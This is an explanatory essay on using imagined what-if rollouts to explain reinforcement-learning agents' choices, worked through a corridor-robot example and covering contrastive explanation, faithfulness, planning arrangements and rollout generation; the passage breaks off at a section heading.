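# Imagined what-if trajectories as explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

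## What an imagined what-if trajectory is and what it can explain

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions by rewarding it for good outcomes. The agent may steer a robot, drive a simulated car or play a game. An imagined what-if trajectory is a prediction of what would happen if the agent took a different action from the one it chose. Comparing it with a prediction for the chosen action can help people understand why the agent acted as it did. The idea belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make trained agents' decisions understandable to the people who build, use or check them.

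### Policies, values and rollouts

At each time step, the agent is in some state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over a whole run, or episode.

Two quantities keep track of how well things are going. The value V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the total to expect if the agent first takes action a, whatever its policy would have picked, and follows the policy after that:

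Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], starting from state s with action a.

Here E is the average over chance events, R₁ is the first reward, R₂ is the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Some agents also have a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In a rollout, the policy picks an action, the world model or a simulator predicts the next state, and this repeats for a chosen number of steps, called the horizon. (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses "rollout" for imagined sequences and "trajectory" for real ones, but other authors use the terms more loosely.) In a what-if rollout, someone overrides the first action, and the policy picks the rest.

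A robot has to reach a charger. Reaching it gives a reward of 10, each step gives −0.5, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Two corridors lead to the charger, and both have one-way doors, so the robot can't turn back after its first step. The long corridor is safe and takes 8 steps, for a total reward of 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6.0. The short one takes 4 steps, for a total of 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8 if the robot doesn't slip. But with probability 0.2 it slips at step 2, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode, for a total of −10 − 2 × 0.5 = −11. The average total for the short corridor is therefore 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−11) = 4.2, so the robot takes the long one.

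### Reasons that lie in the future

Most methods for explaining a single decision by an agent examine the state the agent was in. When the state is an image, they usually produce a saliency map, a heat map over the image that marks the pixels that mattered most to the decision. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 90 works that explain individual actions. Of these, 54 rate the importance of features of the current state, and only five show a sequence of events that the action may lead to.

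For the robot, a good saliency map might highlight a wet patch behind the door of the short corridor. That is useful, but the map could look much the same for a robot that heads for wet floors. It also leaves out the fall, the penalty of 10 and the saving of four steps, which account for the difference between 6.0 and 4.2 but have not happened yet.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) describes an agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In 69.0% of 10,000 recorded episodes, the trained agent ended the game by walking into lava. A heat map of the last frame would presumably highlight the lava, but this explains much less than the rewards still to come. The agent earns 1 the first time it completes each of 22 tasks and loses 0.1 for each lost point of health, so late in the game it has little left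 to gain and can still lose reward. Lava ends the game with no penalty. Just before the agent entered the lava, the estimated value of the state was below zero in 71.84% of cases, and so below the value of stopping. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying eliminated the behaviour. This last result is the most persuasive because it tests the supposed reason by changing it.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) had already made the general complaint about saliency maps. An agent's actions can have effects that interact over long periods, and the paper finds it unclear whether the maps usefully explain such behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) treats them as helpful but not sufficient on their own.

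V and Q also predict the future, but they reduce it to a single number. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) illustrate this in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with a small decision problem in which either first move can lead to a final reward of 2. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever path the agent is going to follow, so nobody can recover the path from the value. Similarly, an action value of 6.0 for the robot could mean eight safe steps or four steps with a 2 in 19 chance of slipping. To tell these apart, one has to see the states along the way, which a rollout provides.

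### Why this rather than that

A rollout of the chosen action does not explain why the agent rejected the alternatives. For example, "The robot will reach the charger in eight steps" doesn't tell an onlooker who has noticed a corridor half as long why the robot isn't taking it.

The philosopher Peter Lipton held in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that explaining an event means giving its causes. But an event has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person asking. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton traces this to the form of the question, which is often "why this rather than that?". He calls the event that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. If other countries had the drought too, it does not explain why the famine struck India rather than them. A failure to store food might explain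 that. On this account, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

The robot's choice works the same way. It takes the long corridor rather than staying put because the charger is worth 10. The charger doesn't explain why the robot takes the long corridor rather than the short one, since both lead to it. That choice is explained by the chance of slipping.

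Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this work to computer scientists in a review that drew on more than 250 social science publications. People tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, so the foil is usually what they expected. Miller also warns that complete accounts of the fact and the foil do not make a contrastive explanation until someone identifies the difference between them. This applies directly to what-if rollouts, because a viewer shown two videos of a robot in two corridors still has to find that difference.

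According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil. These questions, which people typically ask out of curiosity, call for an unbroken causal story about the fact alone. If they are right, a rollout of the chosen action will sometimes be enough, though rarely for someone who expected the robot to go the other way.

### Three questions about the foil

Once there is a foil, it is easy to run together three different questions about it.

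- What would happen if the robot took the short corridor?
- What does the robot expect to happen if it takes the short corridor?
- What would have to be different for the robot to take the short corridor?

What would happen is a fact about the corridor. The robot arrives after four steps four times in five, and otherwise it slips. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present a method for answering such questions. They force a driving agent in a simulator to take its second-best action, let its policy drive on for a few steps, and show the resulting path beside the one the agent actually took. They describe this as answering "what if?" and grant that it does not explicitly answer the original "why".

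An agent's expectations are the predictions in its value function or world model, which it learns in training and which can be wrong. Yau and colleagues compared two blackjack agents, one well trained and the other trained on a small, fixed set of past experience. During training, they recorded the future states that contributed to each agent's action values. The badly trained agent's record gave too much weight to hands that go over 21 after another card, so the agent stopped drawing early. A simulator that deals the cards fairly would not reveal this error.

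The answer to the last question is a counterfactual state, an altered situation in which the policy would have picked the foil. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) calls this a counterfactual explanation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) think it is the explanation that users without technical training need. Someone who wanted the robot to take the short corridor already knows, or can guess, where the corridor leads, but doesn't know what to change so that the robot would take it. Singh and colleagues trained a "reverse" world model to provide that information.

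Questions of this kind run backward, asking what would have been different earlier if something later had been different. As Lipton discusses, they tend to have too many answers, whereas many ordinary counterfactuals, which run from a change now to its effects later, have a clear one. If the robot takes the corridor with the higher value, it will switch when the chance of slipping drops below 2/19 (about 0.105), when the long corridor grows to 12 steps, or when the penalty for a slip is less than 1 instead of 10. All of these answers are correct, and which one is worth giving depends on what the listener can change.

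Authors use "counterfactual" for answers to any of these questions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) says that people often confuse comparing two outcomes with finding the smallest change of input that would produce a different outcome.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation built on a what-if rollout has to face three tests. Fidelity is agreement between the imagined outcome and what the environment would do after the same actions. Faithfulness is agreement between the explanation and the process that produced the agent's choice. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps a person, for instance to predict what the agent will do next. (Readers of the wider literature should beware: one definition that Saulières reports uses "fidelity" for the match with the model's own decision process, which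 is faithfulness in the sense just given.)

An imagined trajectory can accurately show what would have happened without explaining why the agent acted as it did. Suppose an engineer has an accurate simulator, sends the robot down the short corridor a thousand times, and sees it slip in about two hundred runs. Suppose also that the robot was trained in a building where the door to the short corridor was always locked. The engineer has found a good reason to take the long corridor, but the robot's policy favours it only because no other route ever worked. Miller would call the engineer's explanation a justification, an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how it came about. Anyone who believes it will expect the robot to switch corridors once the floor is dry, but the robot will keep taking the long one.

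Now suppose a robot does plan ahead, scoring each corridor with imagined rollouts before it moves, as some of the agents in the survey *World Models* (2026) do. If its world model puts the chance of slipping at 0.5, the short corridor scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−11) = −1.5, and the robot rejects it. An explanation that shows these rollouts is faithful, because the robot made its choice by comparing −1.5 with 6.0. But it is a very inaccurate forecast of what would happen in the corridor. It is useful to a developer looking for errors in the world model, but a building manager who wants to know how slippery the corridor is should not rely on it.

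A what-if trajectory can fail the usefulness test even when it seems to pass the other two. Suppose we correct the world model so that it gives the true chance of 0.2, then show a viewer a single what-if rollout from it. Four times in five, the viewer will see the robot reach the charger in four steps and collect 8, compare this with 6.0 for the long corridor, and conclude that the robot made a mistake. The rollout shows something that could well happen and comes from the model the robot used, but the viewer would have been better off without it.

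An explanation can also satisfy people while having little to do with the agent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language systems, separates faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to humans, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A vivid video of a robot falling over can be convincing even if it isn't faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies can disagree. Usefulness is easier to measure, but researchers often don't measure it. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières reviewed, 55 included a user study.

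### From simulators to the agent's own world model

Early methods needed a simulator, or a substitute for one, in addition to the agent. Van der Waa and colleagues used a learned transition model in 2018, and Amitai and colleagues used a driving simulator in 2023. In 2024, Wenninghoff's *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* presented a prototype that generated the imagined future with the agent's own model and policy. It was based on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on it. Singh and colleagues built on the same agent in 2025. By July 2026, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* listed policy debugging and explanation among the uses of counterfactual rollouts, provided that the rollouts being compared share the same background circumstances and differ only in the decision. To help agents learn better policies, Kim,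 Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, have since trained world models that start from an observed trajectory and predict how it would have gone under other actions, given the same chance events.

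## Establish whether the imagined future plays any part in the agent's choice

Suppose three robots face the two corridors, and all of them take the long one. An engineer has a world model for each robot. Each model puts the chance of slipping in the short corridor at 0.5 and produces the same video of a fall. The engineer then edits all three models so that the robot never slips. The first robot scores imagined trips before it moves. It now scores the short corridor at 8 and the long one at 6.0, so it switches immediately. The second robot used its model only in training, so it keeps taking the long corridor until someone retrains it. The third robot never had a model of its own. The engineer fitted one to make the videos, so the edit changes only the videos.

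The video of the fall was a faithful explanation for at most one of these robots. Watching it isn't enough to tell which one, because that depends on how each robot picks its actions. There are four ways of picking actions to distinguish, since a robot without a world model may still have learned to plan inside its own network.

### Rollouts that the agent scores before it acts

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the agent uses a model to select actions, from background planning, in which it uses the model to update its policy. The agent computes and scores a decision-time rollout before acting, so the rollout's content can change the action.

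MuZero, the game-playing agent introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), works this way. It takes the following steps before each move.

1. A network encodes the observations so far as a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. From there the agent explores a tree of imagined moves. It follows the tree downwards, balancing moves that have scored well against moves it has seldom tried, until it reaches one it has not explored.
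3. The learned model predicts the reward and the next hidden state for that move, and a network estimates the value of everything after it.
4. The agent passes the result back up the tree and updates the average return and the visit count of each move on the path.
5. After a fixed number of these simulations, the agent picks a real move, favouring the moves it visited most. Hamrick and colleagues used 50 simulations per move for Atari games and 150 for Go on a small board.

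Computer-use agents, which are large language models that operate software by clicking and typing, can run a simpler loop. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such agent, WebDreamer. A language model proposes several actions, drops the irrelevant ones and describes in words how each remaining action would change the web page. A language model then rates each imagined outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent executes the action with the highest average rating. In one example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box, and it clicks "Electronics", which scores 0.8.

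*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this loop to desktop software. The adapted loop simulates each of three candidate actions three times and rates each simulation ten times, giving 30 ratings per candidate. A candidate with twelve ratings of 1, twelve of 0.5 and six of 0 has a mean of 0.6 and loses to a candidate with a mean of 0.65.

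In both loops, a log of the rollouts and their scores records what the agent had available when it chose. The rejected candidates are foils that already have what-if rollouts. The predictions may be wrong, and the errors may not show in the scores. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) describes models that predict rewards well but get the effects of actions wrong.

Even when an agent does plan, an explanation may show rollouts that played no part in its choice. If nobody logged the original rollouts, running the loop again may produce different ones, because the language model samples its text at random. The foil that a person has in mind may also not be among the candidates. Suppose the agent simulated only two links and a search box, and someone asks why it didn't use the site's menu. The answer is that the agent never considered the menu. The same model can generate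 a new rollout of the menu, but this would be a post-hoc rollout, made only to explain the choice after the fact.

### How much difference the rollouts make

The loop guarantees only that a rollout could have changed the action. How often a rollout does change it depends on the part of the agent that processes the rollouts, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Gu and colleagues tested this by removing the simulation step and asking the language model to rate the candidate actions directly. This version did a little better than an agent without planning, but much worse than the full WebDreamer. On a benchmark of shopping, forum and classified-ad sites, the full system completed 23.6% of tasks and the agent without planning completed 17.6%. The drop in performance without simulation suggests that the predictions accounted for much of WebDreamer's improvement.

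In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported a much less favourable result. They gave their agents a tutorial for each of 360 desktop tasks. At each step a policy proposed three actions, and a judge, which was the same language model with a different prompt, selected one. In the version of the experiment most favourable to rollouts, they replaced the world model's predictions with real outcomes by copying the virtual machine, carrying out each candidate action on the copy and showing the judge the resulting screenshots. With a mid-sized model and a limit of 50 steps, the agent completed 57.4% of tasks without any rollouts. With perfect rollouts of one, two and three steps, it completed 57.5%, 57.7% and 58.0%.

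Tutorials explain part of this, since they already give the judge each action's purpose. Without tutorials, perfect two-step rollouts raised success from 47.4% to 50.6%, but WebDreamer's predicted rollouts still added almost nothing (47.0% with one step and 47.5% with two), which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. The judge seems to account for the rest. Nguyen and colleagues used another language model to classify 2,116 failures of agents that had perfect rollouts. Most often, the agent misjudged whether the task was complete. The next most common problem was that the judge failed to identify from the future screenshots which action made progress. All the agents in the study used models from one family, and nobody had trained the judges to read rollouts, so better judges may gain more from them.

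Success rates are only indirect evidence about choices, however, because a judge could switch actions often and lose as many tasks as it gains. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Claude Opus 4.8 switched actions when judging predicted phone screens. It overruled the policy's first choice in 797 of 3,000 decisions. In 366 of these, the switch changed whether the action matched the reference action in the dataset. The net gain was 2.5 percentage points, or about 75 decisions, so roughly 220 switches must have helped and 145 must have hurt.

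These switches come from the predictions and the judge together. To separate the two, Tang and colleagues trained pairs of evaluators that differed only in whether they saw the predicted screens. They measured how reliably each evaluator ranked matching actions above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In two experiments, adding the predictions changed this score by −0.0003 and +0.0005. They call this difference the decision value of the predictions, and here they could not distinguish it from zero. But it is an average over many decisions, and they point out that similar averages can hide different choices.

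In one of Nguyen and colleagues' cases, rollouts changed the agent's choice. The agent had to travel to Neptune in a space-exploration program, and the tutorial gave three ways to do it. Without rollouts, the agent pressed G, which did nothing because it had not first clicked on the 3D view, and it ran out of its five steps. With perfect rollouts, it saw all three methods carried out on copies of the machine. Only right-clicking worked, so it right-clicked. "It saw that the other two would fail" is a good explanation of that choice, even though rollouts hardly improve the agent's choices on average. An explainer therefore needs evidence about the particular decision, for example from rerunning it with the rollouts hidden.

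An agent may also have a simulator and not use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) offered nine models that handle both images and text a simulator as an optional tool. In the game and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Some models still called it in fewer than 1% of cases. For an agent like this, the first thing to check is whether the log contains a rollout.

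### Rollouts that trained the policy

In training-time imagination, the agent learns its policy from rollouts in a world model but does not consult them when it acts. DreamerV3, the agent on which both Wenninghoff and Singh and colleagues based their explanations, belongs here. Singh and colleagues list the parts of its world model:

- The sequence model updates a memory, h, from the previous memory, the previous image code and the last action.
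- The encoder turns the current image into a compact code, z, with the help of the memory.
- The dynamics predictor guesses this code from the memory alone, without the image.
- The decoder turns the memory and the code back into an image.
- The reward predictor estimates the reward.
- The continuation predictor estimates whether the episode goes on.

Two more networks take the memory and the code as input. The actor, which is the policy, outputs an action, and the critic estimates the value of the state.

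The agent receives no images during imagination, so the dynamics predictor replaces the encoder. At each step, the actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor predicts the next code. The reward and continuation predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode would have ended. After several steps, training adjusts the critic to better predict the total imagined reward and the actor to choose actions that increase it.

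When the agent acts, the encoder reads the real image, the sequence model updates the memory, and the actor outputs an action. Removing the dynamics predictor, the reward predictor and the critic at this stage would not change the action. The actor depends on the world model for its description of the present, but it doesn't use any prediction of the future.

Wenninghoff's prototype starts its rollout only when a user asks about an action the agent has already taken. Wenninghoff presents the result as a way to understand the agent's plan. That description is too strong for a DreamerV3 agent, which chose its action without such a plan. The user gets a forecast, made by the agent's own model, of where the agent's policy leads.

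That is still more useful than a forecast from an unrelated simulator, because the policy learned from rollouts of this kind. The link is especially close in Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3 that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The agent first learns a world model from videos, then learns to predict actions and rewards from recorded play, and finally improves its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts alone. The world model stays frozen in this last phase, so a rollout made afterwards comes from the same model that generated the rollouts used in training. DreamerV3, by contrast, keeps updating its world model while the actor learns. If its model once exaggerated the risk in the short corridor and later got it right, a rollout from the finished model won't show the falls that taught the actor to avoid the corridor.

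Even with a perfect match, an explanation that dwells on the size of the difference between two imagined totals would describe something Dreamer 4's training ignored. The policy learns from whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than the agent's value estimate, not from how much better or worse it was. A rollout that beat the estimate by 5 pushed the policy no harder than one that beat it by 0.1.

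Some agents can choose actions with or without search. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes, and scored them on a scale from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for full MuZero. Versions that never searched deeply scored a median of 46.7. Using deep search only to compute what the policy should learn raised this to 68.5, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7. None of these versions searched when tested. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning helps mostly during learning. An engineer may well switch the search off after training to save computing time, and a rollout from MuZero's model then plays no part in the agent's choice, just like one from DreamerV3's. Establishing whether a MuZero agent uses its rollouts to choose actions therefore requires the settings of the deployed system as well as the algorithm's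 name.

### Rollouts from a model that the agent never consults

A model-free agent learns a policy or action values from experience without learning a world model. To explain such an agent with rollouts, someone has to supply a simulator, as Amitai and colleagues did for their driving agent, or fit a separate model, as van der Waa and colleagues did.

With an accurate simulator, the rollout shows where the agent's policy would lead from the foil. Yau and colleagues note that this outcome can differ from what the agent expected because of chance events, differences between the training and test environments, biases in the learning method, or training on unrepresentative stored experience.

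One such gap appeared in an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. The simulator is deterministic, so rerunning it from the same start always gives the same path. But the agent receives only a rough description of the situation, sorted into one of 162 boxes. Many slightly different positions fall into the same box and lead to different futures, so the agent's learned expectations were much more spread out than the simulated path. The simulation correctly showed how the cart would move, but it seems it did not show what the agent had learned to expect.

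### Why action values do not reveal the expected future

Yau and colleagues argue that, after training, no general method can use an agent's action values to recover the events it expects. They support this broader claim with their small decision problem, in which the path behind a value could not be recovered from the value.

For example, suppose the robot now starts in a lobby whose only door leads to a hall. From the hall, it can reach the charger by going past the kitchen or past the loading bay. Both routes take seven steps, and the rewards are as before. In the hall, both routes have an action value of 10 − 7 × 0.5 = 6.5. In the lobby, going through the door has a value of 6.5 − 0.5 = 6.0.

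Suppose two robots are trained in this building, and whenever the routes tie, robot A goes past the kitchen and robot B goes past the loading bay. Once training has settled, their tables of action values are identical. A method that works out the expected route from the table must give the same answer for both robots, so it is wrong about at least one of them. This is essentially the whole proof of a result that Yau and colleagues state for any decision problem with more than one optimal policy. They note that the result rules out predicting an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values.

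Looking up how each robot breaks ties and then running it in a simulator would show where the robot will go, which is often what people want to know. But it wouldn't show which route the robot learned the 6.0 from. During training, the robot repeatedly updated the door's value from whichever route looked better at the time. Robot A may have learned most of that value from trips past the loading bay before its estimates for the two routes became equal, but the table stores only the resulting value.

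### Recording expectations during training

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to keep a second table that remembers. They call it a belief map and write it H. For each state s and action a, H(s, a) lists every state–action pair in the problem, with the number of times the agent expects to visit it, discounted by γ. The agent updates it alongside the action values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

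H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

α is the learning rate, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest value there. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. The rules are the same except that one adds up rewards and the other adds up visits.

For robot A, suppose all the value of the door came from trips past the kitchen. Then H(lobby, door) has a 1 for the door and for each of the seven steps past the kitchen. Multiplying each of these eight visits by its reward gives seven values of −0.5 and a final 9.5, which add up to 6.0. A robot that learned from the other route has visits past the loading bay instead, with the same total. If the value came from both routes, the map might show 0.7 visits to each step past the kitchen and 0.3 to each step past the loading bay, which again gives 6.0.

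Yau and colleagues prove this agreement. If both tables start at zero, multiplying the visits by the rewards gives the action values. Every update moves both tables by the same fraction towards matching targets, so the agreement holds throughout training. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

Subtracting one action's map from another's gives a contrastive explanation. For an agent that drives a taxi, this showed that the best and second-best actions belonged to two equally good routes, the same ambiguity as in the lobby but in a larger problem. At another moment, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

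The method has several limitations. The map has to be recorded from the start of training, so the method can't help with an agent that already exists. The map grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. The cart problem has 162 states and 2 actions, or 324 pairs, so its full map has 324 × 324 entries, about 105,000. The guarantee holds only for tables. Deep networks start from random numbers, so the two quantities disagree at first, and Yau and colleagues warn that the map might then show the wrong intention for an agent. The map also adds up expected visits over the whole future without keeping their order, so nobody can play it back as a trajectory. In the taxi problem, for example, the outward and return journeys overlap.

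Yau and colleagues call these expected places "intended outcomes", which also claims more than the map shows. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been at least as good had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. The robot that takes the long corridor intends to reach the charger, because the short corridor would be at least as good if it were certain to lead there. If the long corridor passes a window, the robot expects to pass the window but doesn't intend to. A belief map includes both the charger and the window, so it can't show which one the robot intended.

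### What the proof covers

Yau and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method could generate explanations of this kind, which is broader than what they prove. Their theorem shows only that values alone are not always enough when a problem has several optimal policies. If only one policy is optimal, training has found the correct values, and the explainer knows how the environment works, the explainer can follow the highest-valued action from state to state and recover the future that the values stand for. Real agents seldom meet all these conditions, and the badly trained blackjack agent described earlier failed the second. The theorem is still a reason to distrust recovered expectations in general.

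If an agent plans with a world model before acting, its rollouts can be read from the log and don't need to be recovered. But MuZero, for example, stops each imagined line of play after some number of moves and uses a value estimate for the rest. If most of a move's score comes from that estimate, the log doesn't show the events that made the move attractive, because they are again summarized in a single number.

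Dreamer agents are in between. Their critic is a value function, so the argument applies to it. The world model makes it easy to generate a future that fits the critic's estimate, but it can't be used to identify which of the many futures imagined during training the estimate came from. A post-hoc rollout with the model is still possible, but it is a new prediction, and any claim that it resembles the agent's earlier expectations needs separate evidence.

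### Policies that may plan internally

A network without a world model might still learn to plan. Its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, could represent the moves it is about to make and their results, and those representations could affect its choice. In that case an imagined future plays a part in the choice, but there is no rollout to log.

Researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone whether an imagined future affects an agent's choice. One robot may turn left into the long corridor because its network represents a fall in the short one, while another has simply learned to turn left in this building. The two act alike until something changes. Wenninghoff notes that when an agent acts without an explicit planning step, it is hard to tell whether it is following a long-term plan or merely reacting until it reaches a state it can handle. To find out, researchers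 have to read the predicted moves from the network's activations, alter them, and see whether the action changes.

Until someone does this, a rollout from an outside simulator is at best a guess at what the network represents. DreamerV3's actor and MuZero's policy with the search switched off might also predict the future internally, even though neither uses a rollout to choose actions.

| Arrangement | What the agent computes before acting | What a rollout can show | What remains to be tested |
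|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-time rollouts (MuZero with search, WebDreamer) | Rollouts and scores for its candidate actions | A prediction that the agent had when it chose, and that could have changed the action | Whether the choice changes without the rollout; whether the prediction is right |
| Training-time imagination (DreamerV3, Dreamer 4) | An encoding of the present, then an action | What the agent's own model predicts now; similar predictions trained the policy | Whether the model has changed since it trained the policy; whether the outcome shown influenced what the policy learned |
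| Model-free policy with an outside simulator or fitted model | An action, sometimes by way of action values | Where the policy would lead, if the simulator or model is right | Whether the simulator or model is right; whether the agent learned to expect the same outcomes |
| Model-free policy that may plan internally | An action, perhaps by way of predictions in its activations | Where the policy would lead, and a guess at what the activations represent | Whether the activations contain such predictions; whether altering them changes the action |

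## Generate the chosen and the alternative trajectory

Unless a planning agent has logged a rollout for the foil, someone has to generate one. The procedure is to save the state, force the foil, let the policy continue for k steps, restore the state, run the fact, and pair the two trajectories. This requires an environment that can return to a saved state. A simulator or a world model can do this, but the robot's building can't, because the doors lock behind the robot. *Rollback* (2026), which improves robot policies inside a world model, rewinds the model to past decisions to explore other futures, and notes that no physical environment allows this.

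### In a simulator

Amitai and colleagues' version, COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization), runs a whole episode and generates an alternative trajectory from every state.

1. The policy ranks the actions in the current state, s. Its top choice is the fact and, by default, its second choice is the foil.
2. The simulator executes the foil, and COViz records the state that follows.
3. The policy picks the next action from there, and so on until COViz has recorded k states.
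4. The simulator reloads s.
5. The simulator executes the fact. This leads to the next state of the episode, where the procedure starts again.
6. When the episode ends, COViz pairs each foil trajectory with the states that the episode went through after s.

Amitai and colleagues set k to 7, so their simulated car makes one forced move and then six of its own. The chosen trajectory needs no extra simulation because it comes from the episode itself. Generating a seven-step alternative for each step of an 80-step episode takes another 560 steps of simulation. Amitai and colleagues ran 200 episodes in advance and stored the pairs of trajectories, but someone with a question about a single decision needs only one pair. On the screen, a red rectangle starts on top of the agent's car and moves away from it as the two trajectories diverge.

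The saved state must include everything that affects the future. If the policy has a memory, the engineer must restore it too, or the agent will continue the episode with a record of a move it never made. The state also includes the simulator's random number generator, but whether to restore it depends on the question the explanation should answer.

### In a world model

With a world model like DreamerV3's, the recipe uses the parts described earlier.

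1. Run the real images and actions up to the decision through the encoder and the sequence model. This gives a memory, h, and a code, z. Save a copy of both.
2. Give the sequence model the foil in place of the actor's choice, so that it updates the memory as if the agent had taken the foil.
3. Let the dynamics predictor sample the next code from the memory.
4. Let the actor pick the next action from the memory and the code. Alternate between the model and the actor for k steps.
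5. Restore h and z, and do the same with the actor's own choice.
6. Decode both sequences into images, and keep the predicted rewards.

Wenninghoff's prototype runs this loop only for the chosen trajectory (the fact). It can stop when it predicts that the agent has reached a goal state. Generating an alternative trajectory (a foil) as well requires one substitution in step 2.

Step 5 still matters when the agent has already acted. The difference between the imagined foil and a recording of what really happened includes the model's errors as well as the effect of the action. These errors can be large. Wenninghoff's images are blurry and only 64 by 64 pixels, and the imagined world does not persist, so an agent that walks in a circle may not come back to the same place.

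Two imagined futures can also look alike but end differently. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call this counterfactual collapse. In a maze with repetitive walls, going left and going right produce nearly the same images at first but lead to different places. They measured how well the distance between two imagined futures inside the model predicts whether their outcomes differ. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, five common kinds of world model scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on two tasks. Printing the predicted reward under each video helps the viewer only if the model distinguishes the two futures.

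Zhou and Zhang impose a whole sequence of actions on the model, whereas a what-if rollout imposes only one and then lets the agent carry on as usual. A caption should make clear which kind of trajectory the video shows.

### How many rollouts to draw

COViz generates one foil trajectory per state, which works when chance plays little part. But a single rollout of the robot taking the short corridor will usually end safely, making its choice to avoid the corridor look foolish.

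The chance that n rollouts include at least one slip is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at 14 rollouts (1 − 0.8¹⁴ = 0.956). Even then, the robot's choice may look wrong. If exactly one rollout ends in a slip, the average total is (13 × 8 − 11) / 14 = 6.64, which is still more than the long corridor's 6.0. The average falls below 6.0 only if there are at least two slips, and the chance of that is about 0.80. With 100 rollouts, the average falls below 6.0 more than 99% of the time.

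If a robot's trip down a corridor is imagined 100 times, a sensible display is one video of each outcome with its frequency, such as "slipped in 21 of 100 imagined trips", because few people would watch all 100 videos. When there are only a few samples and the paths are simple, drawing them all on one map also shows the spread, though viewers have to count the outcomes themselves.

A worst-case video suits someone who wants to know how bad things could get. Without a frequency, it misleads in the other direction by making the short corridor look too risky. If the chance of slipping were 0.001, the video of the fall would look the same, but the short corridor would have an average total of 7.98 and the robot ought to take it. Using the model's most likely prediction at every step, instead of sampling, gives a repeatable video that never shows a slip, so it is the worst choice here.

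### What would happen and what would have happened

Suppose the building has a third corridor, where the chance of slipping is also 0.2. An operator sends the robot down the short corridor, and it slips. Would it have slipped in the third corridor?

The interventional question is what would happen, averaged over possible chance events, if someone sent the robot down the third corridor. The robot would slip with probability 0.2, and sampling rollouts is a good way to estimate this.

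The individual counterfactual describes what would have happened on that particular trip, given the chance events that did occur. The answer depends on why the floors are slippery. Suppose a cleaner mops each corridor on one day in five, and the robot slips whenever the floor is wet. The robot would certainly have slipped in the third corridor too if the cleaner mops both corridors on the same days, and certainly would not have if the cleaner never mops both on the same day.

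We can't tell these two buildings apart from the robot's records. The robot takes one corridor per day, and in both buildings it slips on one trip in five, whichever corridor it takes. The cleaner's schedule would be enough to tell which building the robot is in, but it isn't in the data.

The interventional question is normally the right one for explaining why an agent made a choice. The robot had to pick a corridor without knowing whether the floor was wet, so the floor's actual condition can't have been one of its reasons. The individual counterfactual is useful after a failure, when someone wants to know whether a bad decision or bad luck was to blame.

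### Why more data does not settle the individual question

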